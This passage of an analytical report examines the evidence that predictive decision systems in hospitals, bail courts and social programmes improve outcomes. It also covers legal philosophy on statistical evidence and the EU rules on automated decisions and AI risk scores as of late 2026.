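The best-known claim that an alert saves lives has weaker support. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored more than 590,000 patients in five American hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality among 6,877 patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But all of these patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slower ones rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may have responded fastest to patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat, and adjustment can account only for differences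 that appear in the records.

Comparisons over time also need to account for trends that began before a system was introduced. *Digital innovation in healthcare* uses the records of 718,000 patients at four groups of National Health Service hospitals, three of which introduced a sepsis screening tool. The unadjusted odds of death fell by 5% to 12%, but after the researchers allowed for existing trends, they found a significant fall in only two of the three groups.

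Raji and colleagues note that the developer of the Epic Sepsis Model reported an AUROC above 0.80, but *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives a figure of 0.63 from an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised about seven false alarms for each correct alert. These figures make a large benefit unlikely, but the outside test did not measure whether the model helped or harmed patients.

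The model's second version recalculates each patient's risk repeatedly during a stay, so its measured accuracy can depend on how researchers score the forecasts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when they scored each stay by its highest forecast before sepsis began, which is the usual method, and 0.62 when they scored every forecast separately. The usual method gave about six false alarms for each correct one, while scoring every forecast gave 24. The second ratio would be more informative to a nurse who has to respond whenever the risk looks high.

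*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 randomised trials from across medicine, 14 of which tested tools that predict or support decisions. Ten of the 14 had favourable results. In the other four, the tool often interrupted clinicians with alerts that they had to answer. One such tool found many more possible missing diagnoses than normal practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not improve significantly. A count of favourable trials does not show how large the benefits were, and it will be too optimistic if disappointing trials are less likely to be published. Trials that measure what happens to patients are still uncommon in some fields. Of 11 studies of sepsis warnings in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three looked at results in practice as well as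 the model's accuracy.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

People often draw broader conclusions from a model's test score than it supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a model's average error on new cases can be inferred from its test score if the test data are independent of the model, come from the same population as the new cases, and are numerous enough. Broader conclusions need further assumptions. For example, concluding that a risk score will improve decisions requires assuming that its label represents what matters and that the test includes the people about whom decisions will be made.

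In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

More accurate predictions of cost would not have fixed this. The developers would have had to predict something closer to illness.

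### Outcomes that past decisions hide

The second assumption often fails in bail decisions, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge detains the 50 who seem least reliable in person. Five of the 50 released defendants miss court, and 25 of the 50 detained would have missed it. A model trained on the released defendants will forecast a 10% risk for everyone with this record, and it will be well calibrated when tested on other released defendants. But if the court relies on the forecast and releases all 100 defendants, 30 will miss court.

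Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem in their 2018 study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used the fact that courts assign cases almost at random to judges who differ in how many people they release, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, while a strict judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 10 miss court. Researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can use a model to select 10 of them to detain. If eight of those 10 missed court, only seven of the remaining 80 did. The model would then have released as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer missing court, and nobody has to guess what any detained person would have done. The method can test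 only rules that detain more people than the lenient judge does, so it cannot show whether the model would be right to release someone whom every judge detains.

The gains that Kleinberg and colleagues found also depend on the court following the model. In the first year of the Dane County trial, the court departed from the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it had the PSA.

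Ben-Michael and colleagues show how a randomised trial can get round hidden outcomes without comparing judges. Count it as an error if the court releases someone who goes on to commit a crime, or sets bail for someone who would not have committed one if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly. But if N is the share of people who would commit no crime if released, then

share of errors = (released, new crime) + N − (released, no new crime).

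Randomisation makes N the same, on average, with and without the PSA, so N cancels when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. In the preliminary data of Imai and colleagues, 22.4% of people without the PSA were released and then committed a crime, and 52.4% were released and did not. With the PSA, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Errors therefore fell by just under two percentage points, about half the standard error of the estimate. In a slightly updated version of the same data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crime, violent crime or missed court dates.

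They also found that following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have led to worse decisions than the court's own, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. A large language model also did worse than the court. These results are compatible with Meehl's finding that statistical rules match or beat experts, because Meehl compared rules and experts who had the same data, whereas the court also had a police account of each arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. The PSA's recommendations also reflect local policy on how much risk to accept. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime counts as much worse than unnecessary bail.

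### Better predictions or more places

An institution with money to spend can improve its predictions or help more people. Raji and colleagues cite Perdomo (2024) and Fischer-Abaigar and co-authors (2025 and 2026) in favour of wider access. The Johnson County figures allow a rough comparison of the two options.

In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people whom the model ranked highest went back to jail within a year. Ranking people by how many times they had been booked into jail in the previous year would have found about 73, and choosing 100 people at random would have found about 17. Counting bookings would therefore have achieved most of the model's improvement over random selection.

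Suppose the county keeps the simple ranking and pays for more outreach. In the model's test, 46% of the riskiest 5% returned to jail. If the next people on the list would return at the same rate, the county could reach nine more such people with about 20 extra places. Doubling the programme to 200 places would reach 46 more, five times as many as the better model would add. Even a perfect model could reach only 18 more than the existing one, because there are only 100 places.

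These figures count the people the programme reaches, not the returns to jail it prevents. The comparison also holds for returns prevented if outreach prevents the same fraction of returns among everyone it reaches. Which option is cheaper depends on local costs. For a county that already has the data, running a model may cost less than the monthly staff time for 20 extra places, so the model could still be worth buying. But it is a poor substitute for a larger programme if many people who would benefit are still waiting.

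### What further trials would have to compare

The evidence that prediction helps is strongest where it prompted a quick action that staff already knew to be useful, such as giving antibiotics for sepsis. Prediction probably helped at Georgia State as part of a larger programme, and it reduced the use of bail in Utah. Elsewhere, accurate predictions have had weak or uncertain effects. None of these trials compared staff using a more accurate model with staff using a less accurate one, so none directly measured whether greater accuracy improves results.

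Johnson County could compare its model with a count of past bookings by randomly dividing its eligible population in two and using a different method in each half to choose whom to contact. The two methods might select mostly the same people, so the trial would have to be large. To separate the value of predictions from the value of advisers' time, a university would need four groups of students: one with the warnings, one whose advisers have lighter caseloads, one with both and one with neither.

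If managers insist on giving everyone a tool, they can still introduce it in a random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of this kind, called a stepped-wedge trial, for software that predicts cardiac arrest. At any time some places have the tool and others do not, so researchers can separate its effect from a general trend, which was difficult with the British sepsis data. Several of the trial's planners work for VUNO, a company that develops medical AI, so an independent analysis would be useful.

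Other trials can test whether a model identifies the people who will benefit. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes the PRECISE trial, which uses a model to find sepsis patients of a type that seemed to do better on one kind of intravenous fluid in earlier data. For a random half of these patients, an alert prompts doctors to switch to that fluid. The trial can show whether the alert helps these patients, but other patients might benefit just as much. To show that the model is needed to choose who gets the alert, researchers would also have to randomise the alert among those other patients.

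Every trial of a deployed decision system should record what staff do with its predictions. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which a randomly chosen group of caseworkers could see predictions of which employment programme would help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored these predictions, so the pilot was a weak test of whether the advice was good.

Trials also need enough people to detect an effect. If outreach in Johnson County cuts the share of high-risk people who return to jail from 51% to 47.3%, a trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than ten times as many as the county had. Medical researchers have run trials on a much larger scale. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* found 31 randomised trials of AI in heart care, with almost 1.7 million patients in total. A single county could not match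 that, but several counties that used the same model and outreach could pool their results.

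## Whether a person is owed a true finding or a good average result

Trials of decision systems measure average results, so a system that does well in one can still be wrong about a particular person. That person may feel wronged, but an error alone does not give them a fair complaint, because every way of deciding gets some cases wrong. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated a similar problem with court verdicts. The evidence that would produce the most correct verdicts overall can seem an unfair basis for deciding a particular case.

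### A thousand spectators and ten tickets

Suppose 1,000 people watched a show in a stadium and only ten of them paid. The organiser sues one spectator, John, with no evidence beyond these numbers. John is 99% likely to have got in without paying, and a civil claim usually needs only to be more probable than not. If the organiser sued everybody and won every case, the court would be right 990 times and wrong ten times.

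Most people still would not hold John liable on this evidence alone. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, point out that a video recording of John would seem good evidence, even if it made his guilt no more probable than the attendance figures do. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

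The reluctance to rely on statistics alone may be a mistake. Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistics can be enough for liability or even a criminal conviction. Others have tried to justify the reluctance.

### Evidence with the right cause

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a weaving taxi forcing Mrs Smith off the road. She could not see its colour, but six in ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. The probability that Red Cab caused the accident is therefore 0.6, which seems enough for a civil claim.

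Thomson thinks the share of red taxis lacks a causal connection to the fact at issue, because six in ten taxis would be red whichever one was involved in the accident. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would have such a connection, because the taxi's being red would explain the report. Evidence can also point to a cause of the accident, such as a party for Red Cab's drivers that evening that turned into a drunken brawl.

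She does not object to statistics as such. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, the figures can support a rejected applicant's claim of discrimination. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

Thomson thinks the causal connection matters because without it a correct verdict is just luck. A jury that tosses a coin acts unjustly even if the defendant turns out to be guilty. A jury that relies on proportions has a much better reason for its verdict, but that reason doesn't guarantee that the verdict is true. If a taxi looked red to a witness because it was red, that connection does guarantee a true verdict. The jury need not be certain that the connection exists. How sure it must be depends on how much worse it is to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. Rudner made a similar argument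 about accepting hypotheses.

A common objection is that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since we trust witnesses only because people like them are usually right. Thomson can accept this, because the jury uses statistics about witnesses to judge how likely it is that the connection exists.

It is less clear why the defendant should prefer this kind of evidence. A jury that believes a witness who is right 70% of the time will be wrong in the other 30% of cases. An innocent defendant might reasonably prefer a method that is wrong 1% of the time.

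*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) objects that the causal account implies someone is at fault whenever a court convicts an innocent person. If proper evidence has to be connected with guilt, a court that convicts an innocent person never had proper evidence. But an honest witness can mislead a careful court. Thomson's best reply is that the court needs only good reason to believe that the connection exists.

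Courts also sometimes treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient, though the account rules it out. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) discusses this practice in lawsuits over harmful substances. Suppose a disease affects one in 10,000 people not exposed to a chemical and three in 10,000 people who are. If the chemical simply adds cases, it caused about two thirds of those among exposed people, but nobody can tell which ones. A court that required proof that the chemical caused each person's disease would compensate none of them.

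### Evidence that gives people a reason to obey the law

Enoch and colleagues start instead from sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost until the results appear. Someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance does know after checking the numbers in a newspaper, even if a possible misprint leaves a one-in-a-million chance that the ticket won, because the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers if it had. A verdict against John based on attendance is insensitive, because the court would have reached it even if he had paid.

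But Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children. In one system the courts convict only when they know the defendant is guilty, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be "epistemological fetishism".

Their own justification adapts Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character, and concerns John's decision at the gate. If he cares only about money, he will buy a ticket when

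damages × [P(liable | no ticket) − P(liable | ticket)] > price of the ticket.

If the court relies on attendance figures, it will hold John liable whether or not he buys a ticket. The difference in brackets is 1 − 1 = 0, so damages of any size give him no reason to buy one. If the court instead relies on a camera that identifies 70% of gatecrashers and wrongly identifies 1% of people who paid, the difference is 0.69, and a ticket costing 20 is worth buying if the damages exceed about 29.

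In the original crowd, the camera would miss 297 of the 990 gatecrashers, whereas holding everybody liable would produce only ten errors. Relying on the camera would lead to more mistakes about that crowd, but it would give people in the next crowd a reason to pay. Enoch and colleagues therefore justify caring about what each person really did by its effect on outcomes. Before the show, John has this incentive only if he can say, "If I pay, they will not hold me liable." After the show, a verdict against him is sensitive if nearly the same statement is true: if he had paid, they would not have held him liable.

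This account can explain the cases about harmful substances better than Thomson's can. A manufacturer can change the statistics by making its product safer, so holding it liable on statistical evidence still gives it a reason to take care.

Enoch and colleagues accept that incentives are often less simple. For example, John might keep his ticket as proof, and a bus company decides how carefully to operate across thousands of journeys. They see no practical reason for courts to reject good statistical evidence unless incentives give them one.

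The ten people who paid therefore have a weak complaint. If nobody at the stadium could have foreseen the lawsuits, and nothing like them ever happened again, holding everyone liable would not affect anyone's decision to pay. Most people would still think it unfair to the ten. Enoch and colleagues would attribute this discomfort to the court's lack of knowledge, and would not let it decide legal policy. They mention another possibility, that a verdict expresses blame and people should not blame others without knowing they did wrong, but they doubt that its supporters can work out the details.

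The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that courts should look for safety instead of sensitivity. Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre doubt that safety should matter to courts either, so whether a true verdict needs more than a high probability remains disputed.

### From verdicts to risk scores

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a defendant who fully intends to appear in court. A system rates him as likely to miss it because similar people have. If the score depends only on his age and criminal record, it would be the same if he planned to flee. Basing scores on criminal records does give people a reason to avoid getting one, but the defendant can't change the record he already has.

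A forecast, unlike a verdict, concerns an event that has not happened yet, so no one can have witnessed it. There may still be evidence about its causes. A defendant's lack of transport bears on whether they will miss a future hearing, as the drivers' party bore on the accident. A model trained only for accuracy will use such causes if they are in the data, along with any other pattern that predicts well.

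The kind of decision also matters. Enoch and colleagues suggest that statistical evidence may raise no suspicion when an institution is allocating resources. A student who gets an unnecessary reminder about financial aid has little to complain about compared with a defendant who is jailed because of other people's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues consider any use of predictive optimisation illegitimate unless the developer can justify how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. Their February 2023 draft called the practice presumptively illegitimate, whereas the published version argues that it fails "on its own terms". Most of the flaws concern results. For example, good predictions may lead to bad decisions, the training data may not match the people a system is used on, and many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. A good trial could answer many of these objections, but not the objection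 that people need a way to contest decisions and that providing one uses up much of the money saved by automation.

Barocas and colleagues add complaints that can arise even when a prediction is correct. Many American states limit how much car insurers may consider "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse. A bereaved driver may really be more likely to make a claim, because money is short. The objection is that the driver should not pay more for something nobody could control.

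### Everyone generalises

The usual reply is that human judgement also generalises from past cases. Barocas and colleagues take this point from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and illustrate it with an insurer that charges more for red sports cars. Suppose half the owners are careful and have a 4% chance of a costly accident each year, while the other half have a 16% chance. An insurer that knows only the type of car will charge every owner for a 10% risk. A careful owner who installs a device that records their driving may get a price based on 4%, but that figure is also an average over other careful drivers.

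The careful owner therefore cannot reasonably complain about being grouped with others, but could more reasonably complain that the insurer ignored relevant information. Schauer thinks institutions may ignore such information when it would cost more to collect than it is worth. But people can often supply it easily themselves, and software may have no place to record it. In one American system for allocating carers, a form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee. A human decision maker who heard the explanation could have corrected this at once.

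Defenders of risk scores can also cite Meehl's finding to argue that people often make more mistakes than the scores do. Someone who insists on a less accurate human decision accepts a greater risk of being wronged, much like a parent who chooses the worse legal system for their children.

Barocas and colleagues reply that risk scores mostly replace bureaucracies, not individual judgement. Organisations that decide on loans or college places usually have rules, give reasons and hear appeals because individual officials can be biased or careless. Officials' failings are therefore a poor reason to remove these protections. This is a good argument for adding the protections to an accurate score, but it does not show that a less accurate official would be fairer.

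A model that is more accurate than an official may still not be good enough to use. Barocas and colleagues put the AUROC of typical deployed models between 0.7 and 0.8, and ask how accurate a model must be before an agency may use it to help decide whether to separate a child from its parents. They give no figure. The agency could also keep the family together until somebody finds evidence of abuse, an option left out when the model is compared only with a caseworker. Where a mistake would do serious harm, the person affected can fairly ask why the institution acted on a forecast at all.

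### What European law requires

European Union law has separate rules for several of these complaints. The main ones are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, which is being phased in. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Rule | Does it apply now? | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: keep personal data accurate | Yes | Truth about the individual |
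| GDPR: safeguards on fully automated decisions | Yes | The chance to contest |
| GDPR: explain the logic of such decisions | Yes | The chance to contest |
| AI Act: no predicting crime from profiling alone | Yes | Truth about the individual |
| AI Act: accuracy of high-risk systems | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | The quality of results |
| AI Act: explain decisions that use high-risk systems | Apparently, but with uncertain effect | The chance to contest |

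The duty to keep data accurate works best for recorded facts. If a credit file lists a paid debt as unpaid, the person can have it corrected. A score is harder to challenge. If someone with a 30% forecast risk of default repays in full, that does not show the forecast was inaccurate, because 70% of people with an accurate 30% forecast repay.

The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

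In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company that produces such scores can therefore no longer argue that it only supplied a score and somebody else made the decision.

In 2025 the court ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims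 that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The explanation may help a customer find an error, but the ruling does not require the score to be right.

The AI Act's accuracy requirement is closer to a demand for good average performance. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level in the instructions. A system can meet this standard and still be wrong about many people.

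This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The European Union left the GDPR's duties in place.

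The AI Act's right to an explanation applies even when a person makes the final choice, so it covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions miss. Under *Article 113*, most provisions without a date of their own have applied since 2 August 2026, and this right seems to be one of them. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2027 or 2028, so it is unclear whether anybody can use it yet.

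The ban on predicting crime, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to what Thomson wanted. It forbids using AI to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them or their personality traits, however accurate such assessments are on average. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.
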